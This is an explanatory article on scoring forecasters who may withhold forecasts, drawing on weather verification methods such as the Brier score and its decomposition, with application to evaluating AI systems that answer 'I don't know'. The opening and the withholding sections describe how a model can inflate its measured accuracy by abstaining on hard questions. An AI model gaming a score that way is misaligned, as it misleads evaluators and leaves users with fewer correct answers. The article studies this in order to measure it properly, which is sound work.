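# Evaluating AI systems that decline to answer: methods from weather forecast verification

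## Why a system can look more reliable by answering less

Forecast verification measures the quality of past forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists have practised it since the nineteenth century, and much of what they learned concerns scores that make forecasters look better than they are. This can happen when forecasters are free to choose when to forecast. Someone who forecasts only on easy days will have a good record on those days, but we can't tell from it how well they would have done on the others.

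An AI system that may reply "I don't know" can raise its measured accuracy by answering fewer questions. Suppose a language model answering all 100 questions on a test would get 49 of the 50 easiest right and 31 of the other 50, for an accuracy of 80%. If it answers only the easiest 50, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 98%, though the model itself has not improved. Its user gets 31 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is better for the user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the 98% figure doesn't measure.

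### Forecasts, outcomes and base rates

An event is something that either happens or does not within stated limits, such as at least a millimetre of rain at a given station tomorrow. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. The base rate, or climatology, is the long-run frequency of the event, which anyone can use as a forecast.

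Easy cases inflated accuracy figures even in the early days of forecast verification. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme in 1884 and reported that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. That figure included "no tornado" forecasts as well as "tornado" ones. Tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicted one would also have been right almost every time.

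The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group, warns that a forecaster can artificially lower the false alarm rate by predicting rain less often. In the group's made-up year of daily forecasts, rain falls on 105 of the 365 days. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them, which gives a hit rate of 78% (82 of the 105 wet days) and a false alarm rate of 15% (38 of the 260 dry days). Someone who never predicted rain would have a false alarm rate of zero and be right on 71% of days, but would miss every wet day. Verifiers therefore read the hit rate together with a measure of false alarms.

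The most common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

### Leaving out the hard days

Take 100 days on which a forecaster gives a probability of rain. It rains on 30 of them, so the base rate is 0.3.

| Weather | Days | Forecast | Days with rain | Brier score of the forecast | Brier score of the base rate |
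|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Rain band approaching | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Doubtful | 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| All days | 100 | | 30 | 0.150 | 0.210 |

If the forecaster stays silent on the 40 doubtful days, each of those days becomes an abstention, or withheld forecast, meaning that the forecaster could have answered but chose not to. Coverage, the share of all cases that have a forecast, falls from 100% to 60%. The answered-only score, the average over the answered cases, improves from 0.150 to 0.09, although the 60 remaining forecasts are unchanged. When the average is of right and wrong answers, as in the example of the 100 questions, it is also called selective accuracy.

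A filled score is an average over all cases that replaces each withheld answer with a fallback, which is whatever the user would rely on instead, such as the base rate, a search or another adviser. With the base rate as fallback, the forty doubtful days score 0.25 and the filled score is 0.154. This is only slightly worse than the 0.150 for answering every day, because a forecast of 0.4 adds little to a base rate of 0.3. If the forecaster had instead withheld forecasts on the ten days with a rain band approaching, the filled score would have been 0.186, an increase nine times as large as the one from withholding the forty doubtful forecasts.

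Verifiers often restate such figures as skill, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the maximum possible improvement. Measured against always forecasting the base rate, which scores 0.210, the complete set of forecasts has a skill of 29%. Withholding forecasts on the doubtful days lowers the skill to 27%, and withholding them on the days with a rain band lowers it to 11%.

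Machine learning designers often optimise the answered-only score itself. In *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting*, Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) build forecasting programs that may abstain, for uses such as medicine, where a wrong prediction can be harmful. They minimise selective risk, the expected loss per step of the forecast that the program issues, and they impose a minimum coverage because otherwise a program could simply abstain every time. For programs that must issue a whole forecast or none, they prove that the best rule is to estimate the expected loss of each forecast and withhold those above a cut-off, set so that coverage just meets the minimum. This rule removes the hardest cases by design, which makes sense where a doctor takes them over. But selective risk and coverage do not measure how useful the withheld forecasts would have been.

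### Kinds of silence

Forecasts can be missing for reasons nobody chose, such as a computer crash or a failed sensor. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City, comparing two statistical systems, the local forecast office and persistence (the previous day's temperature used as the forecast). They kept only days for which all four forecasts and the observation were available. Deleting incomplete days does little harm if the gaps fall at random. But if one of the four were a forecaster who skipped doubtful days, this rule would remove those days from all four records.

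Even answers missing by accident are not always missing at random. A program with a time limit will run out of time more often on hard questions than on easy ones, so an evaluator has reason to check whether the missing cases resemble the rest before dropping them.

Language models also refuse questions because the developer's rules forbid an answer, regardless of what the model could have produced. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes these policy refusals from epistemic abstention, in which the system declines because its confidence falls below a threshold. Ravikumar would leave policy refusals to safety benchmarks, because including them would confound a test of capability. Ravikumar also treats an abstention as an action that the model selects, not as a missing prediction. In a transcript, "I can't help with that" may have either cause, so an evaluator who wants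 to measure abstention needs either a recorded reason or a set of questions that no policy forbids.

Two other cases require care when counting abstentions. A program may withhold only part of a forecast. In one scheme that Stradiotti and colleagues study, the program forecasts the first few steps and then stops, so coverage has to be counted in steps. The other case is a day without a tornado warning, where a weather service issues such warnings. The public takes the lack of a warning to mean that no tornado is expected, and verifiers count a tornado on that day as a miss, so the day is not an abstention.

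### Three kinds of goodness

What a forecaster loses by staying silent depends on what makes a forecast good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is how closely forecasts match observations. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

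A forecast's quality and its value can differ. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. A numerical model may predict scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it might be very valuable to the person writing the public forecast.

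Verifiers can mostly assess only the quality of forecasts. Brooks and Doswell point out that consistency is the only kind of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control, and that it is difficult for anyone else to check. They had no access to the forecasters' judgements and had not studied the users, so they could learn very little from their 590 forecasts beyond quality. An evaluator who has only a list of questions, a model's replies and the correct answers is in much the same position.

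Consistency compares a forecast with the forecaster's belief, and quality compares it with the outcome, so neither can be assessed for a withheld forecast. Only value directly reflects the effect of withholding. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. A commuter who gets no forecast must still decide whether to take an umbrella, and has to rely on the fallback. User value is the expense that a forecast saves a particular user compared with that fallback.

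Doubt also may not be a good reason to decline to answer. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy criticized forecasters who leave their uncertainty out of what they publish, calling this "an extreme form of inconsistency". A forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow's weather can state a probability of 0.4, which gives the user more information than no forecast. A system that can only abstain or answer without expressing uncertainty doesn't have that option, so abstaining may be more honest.

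### What a proper score protects

A score should not reward forecasters for stating a probability other than the one they believe. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by stating a different probability. It is strictly proper if stating any different probability would make their expected score worse.

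The Brier score passes the stricter test. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q and states p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the forecaster states, and its minimum is zero, when p equals q. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) calls this term the divergence and the remaining term, q(1 − q), the entropy. He also shows that other strictly proper scores split in the same way.

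Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between probability and outcome, rather than the squared difference, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes 0.4 then expects a score of 0.48 from stating 0.4 and 0.40 from stating 0, so forecasters do better by rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects 0.24 from stating 0.4 and 0.40 from stating 0, so the honest forecast scores better.

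This protection applies only to the cases the forecaster answers. No choice of p removes the term q(1 − q), which is largest for an even chance and shrinks towards zero as the forecaster becomes sure, but leaving the case out does. Under an answered-only average, a forecaster who drops any case whose q(1 − q) is above the current average can therefore expect the average to improve. This happened with the doubtful days in the table, where q(1 − q) was 0.24 against an average of 0.150. A strictly proper score does not penalise these omissions, because every probability the forecaster did state was honest.

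Filling each gap with a fallback forecast of b, the base rate, changes the incentive. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, silence has an expected score of (b − q)² + q(1 − q), which is never better than the q(1 − q) expected from an honest forecast. On a doubtful day the difference is 0.1², or 0.01. But an overconfident forecaster may do worse than the base rate on some days, and withholding those forecasts will then improve the filled score, as it should.

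### The narrow meaning of reliability

In everyday speech, "reliable" means dependable, but in verification, reliability (also known as calibration) means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, over many days with a forecast of 0.3, it rains on about 30% of them. The forecaster in the table was perfectly reliable over all 100 days and also over the 60 that were left, when it still rained on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.1 and 90% of the days with a forecast of 0.9. The better answered-only score therefore did not come from better reliability.

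A reliable forecast is not necessarily useful. Bröcker observes that the base rate is always a reliable forecast, but that many people would agree it is not very informative. It lacks resolution, which is how much observed frequencies differ between cases given different forecasts. The Brier score can be split into parts that measure reliability and resolution separately, and a forecaster may do very well on one and badly on the other. Someone who gives a 0.9 chance of rain before every dry day and a 0.1 chance before every wet day has very poor reliability but perfect resolution, and a user who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and predict rain correctly every time.

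## Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the Brier score of a set of forecasts into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term reflects how hard the events were to forecast. The calculation needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. For example, it can be applied to a new forecaster who gives a probability of rain on each of 100 days.

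| Stated probability | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| All days | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 17.0 |

The Brier score is 17.0 divided by 100, or 0.170. The base rate is 0.5, and a forecast of 0.5 every day would have scored 0.25.

### Deriving the three terms

Begin by grouping the days by stated probability. In a group where the forecaster stated p and it rained on a share f of the days, the squared error is (1 − p)² on the wet days and p² on the dry ones. The group's average score is therefore

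f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the same identity that makes the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Now average over the groups, giving each a weight w equal to its share of all days:

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² + Σ w f(1 − f).

For the 100 days this is 0.004 + 0.166. The first sum is already the reliability term. The second sum can be split again by comparing each group's frequency with the base rate b. The weighted average of the f values is b, so the weighted average of their squares is b² + Σ w(f − b)². It follows that

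Σ w f(1 − f) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)²,

and the complete decomposition is

Brier score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

= reliability term − resolution + uncertainty.

In the record, reliability is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004, all of it from the 40 days with a forecast of 0.1, when it rained twice as often as forecast. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.084. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0.004 − 0.084 + 0.25 = 0.170, as before.

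Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's and makes the terms easier to interpret. It compares three sets of forecasts for the same days: the forecasts as issued, a recalibrated set, and the base rate. Recalibrating replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, so here every 0.1 becomes 0.2. The three sets score 0.170, 0.166 and 0.250. The reliability term is the first score minus the second, which is the improvement from recalibrating. Resolution is the third minus the second, which is how far the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate.

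### What raises and lowers each term

A high reliability term is bad, despite its name. The term is zero when every stated probability matches the observed frequency in its group, and it grows with the square of the mismatch, so an error of 0.2 adds four times as much to it as an error of 0.1 on the same number of days. A forecaster can reduce it without knowing anything more about the weather. For example, if the event occurred on 20% of the past days given a probability of 0.1, the forecaster can state 0.2 on such days instead.

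Higher resolution is better. Resolution is zero if rain is equally common in every group, and it reaches its maximum, the uncertainty, if every group is either entirely wet or entirely dry. The forecast probability p attached to each group does not appear in the formula, so a forecaster can raise resolution only by sorting the days into groups better, not by relabeling the groups.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened, or its base rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the base rate is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at a base rate of 0.1 and about 0.01 at a base rate of 0.01. According to the Joint Working Group's online guide, hosted by CAWCR, the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. A forecaster cannot change the uncertainty of a fixed set of days, but withholding some forecasts changes which days are in the set.

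Skill relative to the base rate equals resolution minus the reliability term, divided by uncertainty, which here gives (0.084 − 0.004)/0.25 = 0.32. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds the reliability term. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster who fails this test. The true probability of the event takes six values with equal frequency, from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.1. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 1 whenever the truth is 0.55. Resolution is 0.029 and the reliability term is 0.034, so although this forecaster states the true probability five times out of six, they do worse than someone who always states the base rate of 0.3.

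### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each group (vertical axis) against the stated probability (horizontal axis). The record of 100 days gives three points, at (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). The diagonal marks perfect reliability. A point lies above it when the event happened more often than the forecaster said, as on the 0.1 days, and below it when the event happened less often.

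A horizontal line at the base rate marks zero resolution, and resolution falls as the curve through the points gets flatter. The reliability term is the weighted average of the squared vertical distances from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the same average of squared distances to the horizontal line. Many diagrams include a "no skill" line halfway between the two. A point closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line adds to skill. At a stated probability of 0.1, the halfway line is at 0.3. The observed 0.2 is below it and so closer to the diagonal, and those 40 days contribute 0.4 × (0.3² − 0.1²) = 0.032 to the total improvement of 0.080 over the base rate.

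The Met Office, Britain's weather service, explains such diagrams to users of its seasonal forecasts in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*. Its example covers 16 years of forecasts of the probability that temperatures in North America would be in the top fifth of the historical range. When the forecast probability was 65%, such temperatures occurred about 55% of the time. The curve rises less steeply than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfident forecasts. A user can correct for this by reading 65% as 55%. The Met Office takes the rising curve as evidence of "some reliability", but in Murphy's terms it is evidence of resolution.

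Reliability diagrams usually come with a histogram showing how often the forecaster stated each probability, and therefore how many cases each point represents. The histogram also shows sharpness, the tendency to state probabilities far from the base rate. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a very sharp forecaster can still be wrong.

### Why reliability alone proves little

A forecaster who says 0.5 every day produces a diagram with a single point, on the diagonal. The reliability term is zero, but so is resolution, and the Brier score is 0.25. The table compares this forecaster with others who also face 100 days with a base rate of 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25 for all of them.

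| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record above | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 32% |
| The same, recalibrated | 0 | 0.084 | 0.166 | 34% |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Cautious: 0.4 on 50 days (20 wet), 0.6 on 50 days (30 wet) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 4% |
| Reversed: 0.9 before every dry day, 0.1 before every wet day | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.810 | −224% |

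Someone choosing by reliability alone would prefer the cautious forecaster to the one in the record, who has eight times as much skill. If they chose by resolution alone, they would favour the reversed forecaster, whose forecasts would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value.

A forecaster can also be perfectly reliable while ignoring information it has. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider two equally common kinds of case, one where the event has a probability of 0.9 and one where it has a probability of 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly reliable, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a forecaster who tells the two kinds apart. They call the difference of 0.16 a grouping loss, because the constant forecast gives different kinds of case the same probability.

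The record of 100 days might contain such a loss. Suppose an east wind blew on 15 of the 30 days with a forecast of 0.5, and it rained on those 15 days but not on the other 15. A forecaster who had checked the wind could have forecast 1 for the days with an east wind and 0 for the others, raising resolution from 0.084 to 0.159 and lowering the Brier score to 0.095. The original reliability diagram would not show this loss, because the point at (0.5, 0.5) lies on the diagonal. Recalibration could not recover it, because all 30 days would get the same new probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that a forecaster can reduce the grouping loss only by changing the forecasts so that they retain more of the available information.

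### Other scores and better-informed forecasters

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into the same three terms, which are built from the score's entropy (the expected score when the stated probability is correct) and divergence (how much worse the expected score gets when a different probability is stated). Uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate. Resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the observed frequencies, and reliability is the average divergence between the stated probabilities and those frequencies. For the Brier score, the divergence is a squared difference, which gives Murphy's formula.

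The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 100 days it is 0.523, which splits into reliability of 0.018, resolution of 0.188 and uncertainty of 0.693. Skill is 24%, compared with 32% under the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes errors close to 0 or 1 more heavily, so the penalty for forecasting 0.1 when the frequency was 0.2 is about twice as large relative to resolution. The choice of score therefore affects how much a given fault matters, even though the same three terms appear each time.

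Bröcker also gave a reason to care about resolution that does not depend on scores, based on the idea of one forecaster being better informed than another. Forecaster A is "sufficient" for forecaster B if A, using only A's own forecasts and random draws, could produce forecasts with the same statistical relation to the outcomes as B's. A's forecasts then contain at least as much information about the weather as B's. Bröcker proved that, in this case, A's resolution is at least as high as B's under every strictly proper score, and that the difference is the average divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies.

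The simplest case is a forecaster who merges two groups. Suppose B copies the forecaster in the record but gives a single probability on all the days when that forecaster gave 0.1 or 0.5. Of those 70 days, 23 were wet, a frequency of 0.329. B's resolution is 0.069, down from 0.084. The drop of 0.015 is the average squared distance between 0.329 and the separate frequencies of 0.2 and 0.5.

If A's forecasts are unreliable, A can score worse than B despite being better informed. Often neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, for instance when one is better at predicting storms and the other at predicting drizzle. Bröcker thinks it plausible that their ranking then depends on which score the evaluator uses.

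### How the choice of groups changes the answer

The record was easy to group because the forecaster used only three probabilities. A computer model may produce a different probability every day. If each day is its own group, the observed frequency in every group is 0 or 1. Resolution then reaches its maximum, which equals uncertainty, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score, however good or bad the forecasts are. Evaluators avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, such as all those between 0.2 and 0.3, and treating each bin as a group.

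When forecasts are grouped into bins, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two further terms make up the difference. One is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, and the other reflects how much forecasts and outcomes vary together within a bin. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. With only a few bins, the sum of the three usual terms was up to 25% higher than the true Brier score, because the wide bins lost much of the forecasts' resolution.

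Stephenson and colleagues add the discrepancy to resolution, while Siegert, whose method subtracts one score from another, includes it in reliability. Two published resolution figures may therefore not be comparable, even when both come from the same forecasts.

The number of bins also affects the diagram, so an evaluator could choose the version that looks best. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the 2016 monsoon season. The curves differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and with 10 bins a sharp spike appeared near a probability of 0.25.

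They solve this by letting an algorithm choose the bins. It sorts the forecasts by stated probability, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the event was more common after the lower forecast than after the higher one. It stops when the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. The resulting terms always add up to the score. The method assumes that a higher forecast does not mean a lower chance of the event. The reversed forecaster in the table above breaks that assumption, so the algorithm would merge all of that forecaster's days into one group, and the resolution would be zero.

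Dimitriadis and colleagues call their versions of the reliability term and resolution "miscalibration" and "discrimination". For Niamey they compared four forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's 52-member ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| The ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
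| Statistical model using past data only | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of one of the world's leading weather models, had a Brier score above the uncertainty of 0.244, so it did worse than the base rate. Its poor score came mostly from miscalibration. It was better than the extended climatology at telling wet days from dry ones (discrimination), which the Brier score alone doesn't show. Statistical correction removed nearly three quarters of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 86 days, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

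### Small samples

Even a perfectly reliable forecaster will rarely have a reliability term of zero. If the true chance of rain is 0.1 on each of 40 days, the expected number of wet days is 4, but there may well be 3 or 6. The formula squares these chance differences, so they cannot cancel out. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the usual calculation overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty on average, while its estimate of resolution can be too high or too low.

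The first error adds q(1 − q)/N to the expected reliability term for each group of days with true probability q, where N is the total number of days. In a group of n days, the mean squared difference between the observed frequency and q is q(1 − q)/n, and the group's weight is n/N, so n cancels. For a perfectly reliable forecaster who states 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over 100 days, the three groups together add (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/100, or 0.0043.

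The record's reliability term of 0.004 is no larger than a perfectly reliable forecaster should expect. The 0.1 forecasts look more suspicious on their own, because 8 or more wet days out of 40 would occur only about 4% of the time if the true chance were 0.1. The total stays low because the other two groups happen to match their forecasts exactly.

Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can be entirely free of bias, but they offer one with less bias. Siegert writes out their formulas. The correction subtracts (1/N) Σ n f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from both reliability and resolution, and adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty. For the 100 days, the corrected terms are −0.001, 0.081 and 0.253, which still give a Brier score of 0.170. The reliability term is negative because the observed mismatch was smaller than chance alone would usually produce. A squared distance cannot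 be negative, and Ferro and Fricker recommend a further adjustment for such cases.

The bias grows as coverage shrinks. Suppose the perfectly reliable forecaster answers on only 20 of the 100 days, chosen at random, and still uses all three probabilities. The expected reliability term rises from 0.0043 to 0.43/20, or 0.0215, although the forecaster is as reliable as before. Comparing this uncorrected figure with that of a forecaster who answered every day would therefore be unfair. If the forecaster instead declines to answer on every day in one group, that group's share of the bias disappears, so an evaluator has to recalculate the correction for the remaining cases. Using more bins for the same number of days also increases the bias.

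Correcting the bias does not remove the random error. Siegert simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each from the forecaster who says 1 when the true probability is 0.55. The usual reliability term was too high by 0.003 on average, and the corrected term was too low by about 0.001. But the term's standard deviation across records was 0.012, four times the original bias. Siegert also derives error bars for each term, which matter more than the correction when an evaluator has only one record. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram to show how far a perfectly reliable forecaster's curve would usually deviate from it.

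Small samples also make recalibration look better than it is. The recalibrated forecasts in the table scored 0.166 on the same 100 days used to choose the correction from 0.1 to 0.2. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that this kind of calculation overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. It is fairer to choose the correction using some days and score the recalibrated forecasts on others.

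### Skill that comes from mixing different base rates

The decomposition uses a single base rate for all cases, so forecasters who know only the local base rate can appear skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two small islands where the temperature varies at random around each island's own average. The event to be forecast is a temperature above zero, and the best possible forecast is the island's base rate for that event. When Hamill and Juras pooled the forecasts from both islands and calculated skill in the usual way, they found positive skill, which grew as the difference between the islands' climates increased.

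Suppose that the average is one standard deviation above zero on the first island and one below on the second. The event then has a probability of 0.84 on the first and 0.16 on the second, and the pooled base rate is 0.5. Forecasters who state their island's own base rate have a reliability term of zero and a Brier score of 0.133. Forecasting the pooled base rate gives a score of 0.25, so these forecasters appear to have a skill of 47%. All of that apparent skill is resolution that comes from knowing which island is warmer, and the forecasters have zero skill on each island when measured against that island's own base rate.

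Real forecasts show the same effect. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of computer forecasts for the United States on whether they correctly predicted at least 5 millimetres of rain in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of the event after removing those expected by chance. Perfect forecasts score 1 and random ones score 0. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they divided it into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class separately and averaged the results.

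Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is common. In another experiment by Hamill and Juras, forecasts had no skill on one island and were good on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both, the pooled threat score was 0.19, roughly midway between the islands' own scores of 0 and 0.42. Hamill and Juras then made the second island's temperatures more variable, so that the event happened there on 26% of days instead of 3%. The second island's own score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score rose to 0.50, which means the first island now had little effect on the pooled score.

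A reference forecast can be too weak even at a single place. Siegert argues that the reference should be the fallback people would use if the forecasts were unavailable, and that the long-run average is often a poor choice. He examined forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend, using a score related to the Brier score that applies to quantities such as temperature and is expressed in degrees. Resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average but only 0.043 against a simple prediction based on the previous summer. The reliability term was the same either way, because it does not involve the reference.

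Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for groups of cases with similar base rates and then, if a single number is needed, taking a weighted average. Each group has fewer cases, so the estimates are noisier and the small-sample bias is larger. Where the records are too short for this, they suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that local base-rate forecasts score zero, as they should, before relying on any skill score.

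## What withholding does to each part of the score

Murphy's decomposition requires a stated probability for every day, so an evaluator cannot apply it directly to a record with gaps. One solution is to treat each gap as a forecast of the base rate b, as in a filled score, and decompose the result.

### Why silent days cancel out

Suppose the forecaster is silent on a share s of all days, and it rains on a share g of those silent days. With b in the gaps, the silent days add s(b − g)² to the reliability term and s(g − b)² to resolution. These two amounts are equal, and the Brier score adds the first and subtracts the second, so they cancel. This leaves

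filled score = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where both sums cover only the answered groups, but each weight w is still a share of all days. The base rate alone scores b(1 − b), so

skill = [Σ w(f − b)² − Σ w(p − f)²] / b(1 − b).

This is the usual formula for skill, except that resolution and the reliability term are summed over the answered days but divided by the total number of days. Siegert's method of subtracting one score from another gives the same result more directly. Skill compares the forecaster with someone who always states b, and on silent days their forecasts are the same, so those days add nothing to the difference between their scores.

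Each answered group therefore adds w[(f − b)² − (p − f)²] to the improvement over the base rate. In the record of 100 days, the 0.1 forecasts add 0.032, the 0.5 forecasts add nothing and the 0.9 forecasts add 0.048. Withholding a whole group removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

### Which forecasts are worth withholding

The table shows the effect of withholding each group in turn. The reliability and resolution terms are sums over the answered days, divided by all 100 days.

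| Withheld | Answered-only score | Reliability term | Resolution | Filled score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 32% |
| The 0.1 forecasts | 0.170 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.202 | 19% |
| The 0.5 forecasts | 0.136 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 32% |
| The 0.9 forecasts | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.218 | 13% |
| Everything | none | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0% |

All of the record's miscalibration is in the 0.1 forecasts, so withholding them reduces the reliability term to zero and leaves every point in the reliability diagram on the diagonal. But those forecasts were useful, because 0.1 was much closer to the observed frequency of 0.2 than the base rate was. Without them, the filled score worsens from 0.170 to 0.202 and skill falls from 32% to 19%.

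The answered-only score does not reflect this loss. It stays at 0.170 because the 60 remaining days are, on average, exactly as hard for this forecaster as the original 100. Decomposing the score for those 60 days alone would hide the loss in a different way, because they are wetter. Their base rate is 0.7, so uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21 while resolution falls to 0.040.

An ordinary decomposition program, given the filled record, would group the 40 silent days with the 30 days actually forecast at 0.5. Only 23 of those 70 days were wet, so the reliability term would be 0.021, five times that of the complete record, even though every probability the forecaster stated was correct. The filled score would still be right, because the same error appears in resolution and cancels out. An evaluator who wants to report the terms separately should calculate them from the answered days.

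Withholding the 0.5 forecasts does not change the filled score. Users who know the base rate are unaffected, because the forecaster was only repeating it. Yet the answered-only score improves from 0.170 to 0.136, and skill on the answered days rises from 32% to 46%. This apparent gain comes entirely from dividing by 70 days instead of 100, which raises resolution from 0.084 to 0.120.

Withholding a forecast that is worse than the base rate improves the score. If the record gains 20 days on which the forecaster says 0.8 but it rains on only 10, the base rate is still 0.5, and the Brier score for all 120 days is 0.198. If the forecaster withholds the new forecasts, the filled score is 0.183, an improvement of 0.015, and skill rises from 21% to 27%. The forecaster deserves credit for withholding them, since anyone who relied on the 0.8 would have been worse off than with the base rate.

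Withholding improves the filled score exactly when the forecast is further from the observed frequency than the base rate is. If the forecast chance of rain is 0.8 and the base rate is 0.5, withholding improves the score when it rains on fewer than 65% of the withheld days. This threshold is halfway between the forecast and the base rate, and lies on the "no skill" line of the reliability diagram.

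The forecaster could often score even better by correcting the forecast. If it rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.8, withholding those forecasts would score better than giving them, but changing them to 0.6 would score better than withholding them by 0.01 per day. Withholding helps a forecaster who knows that a certain kind of forecast tends to fail but doesn't know how to correct it.

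This rule uses the observed frequency of the withheld cases, which may differ from that of the rest of their group. If a forecaster removed just the eight wet days that had a forecast of 0.1, the filled score would improve from 0.170 to 0.125. The forecaster would deserve that improvement only if they chose those days in advance, rather than deleting them after the rain fell. An evaluator therefore needs each abstention to be recorded before the outcome is known. Chance can also make good forecasts look bad in hindsight. If the true probability is 0.8 on each of 20 days, there is about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will be wet, which would put the observed frequency below 65%.

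### When users can interpret the silence

Filling with the base rate assumes that users learn nothing from silence. But if a forecaster is silent only when they would have said 0.1, users who keep track will notice that it rains on 20% of the silent days. If they treat silence as a forecast of 0.2, the filled score is 0.166, which is better than the score for the complete record because the users have in effect recalibrated the 0.1 forecasts.

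The result depends on how users interpret the silence. If they act as though it means a probability c, the filled score is

0.166 + 0.4(c − 0.2)².

At c = 0.1 this gives the original 0.170, and at c = 0.5 it gives the 0.202 in the table. The forecaster behaves the same way in all three cases.

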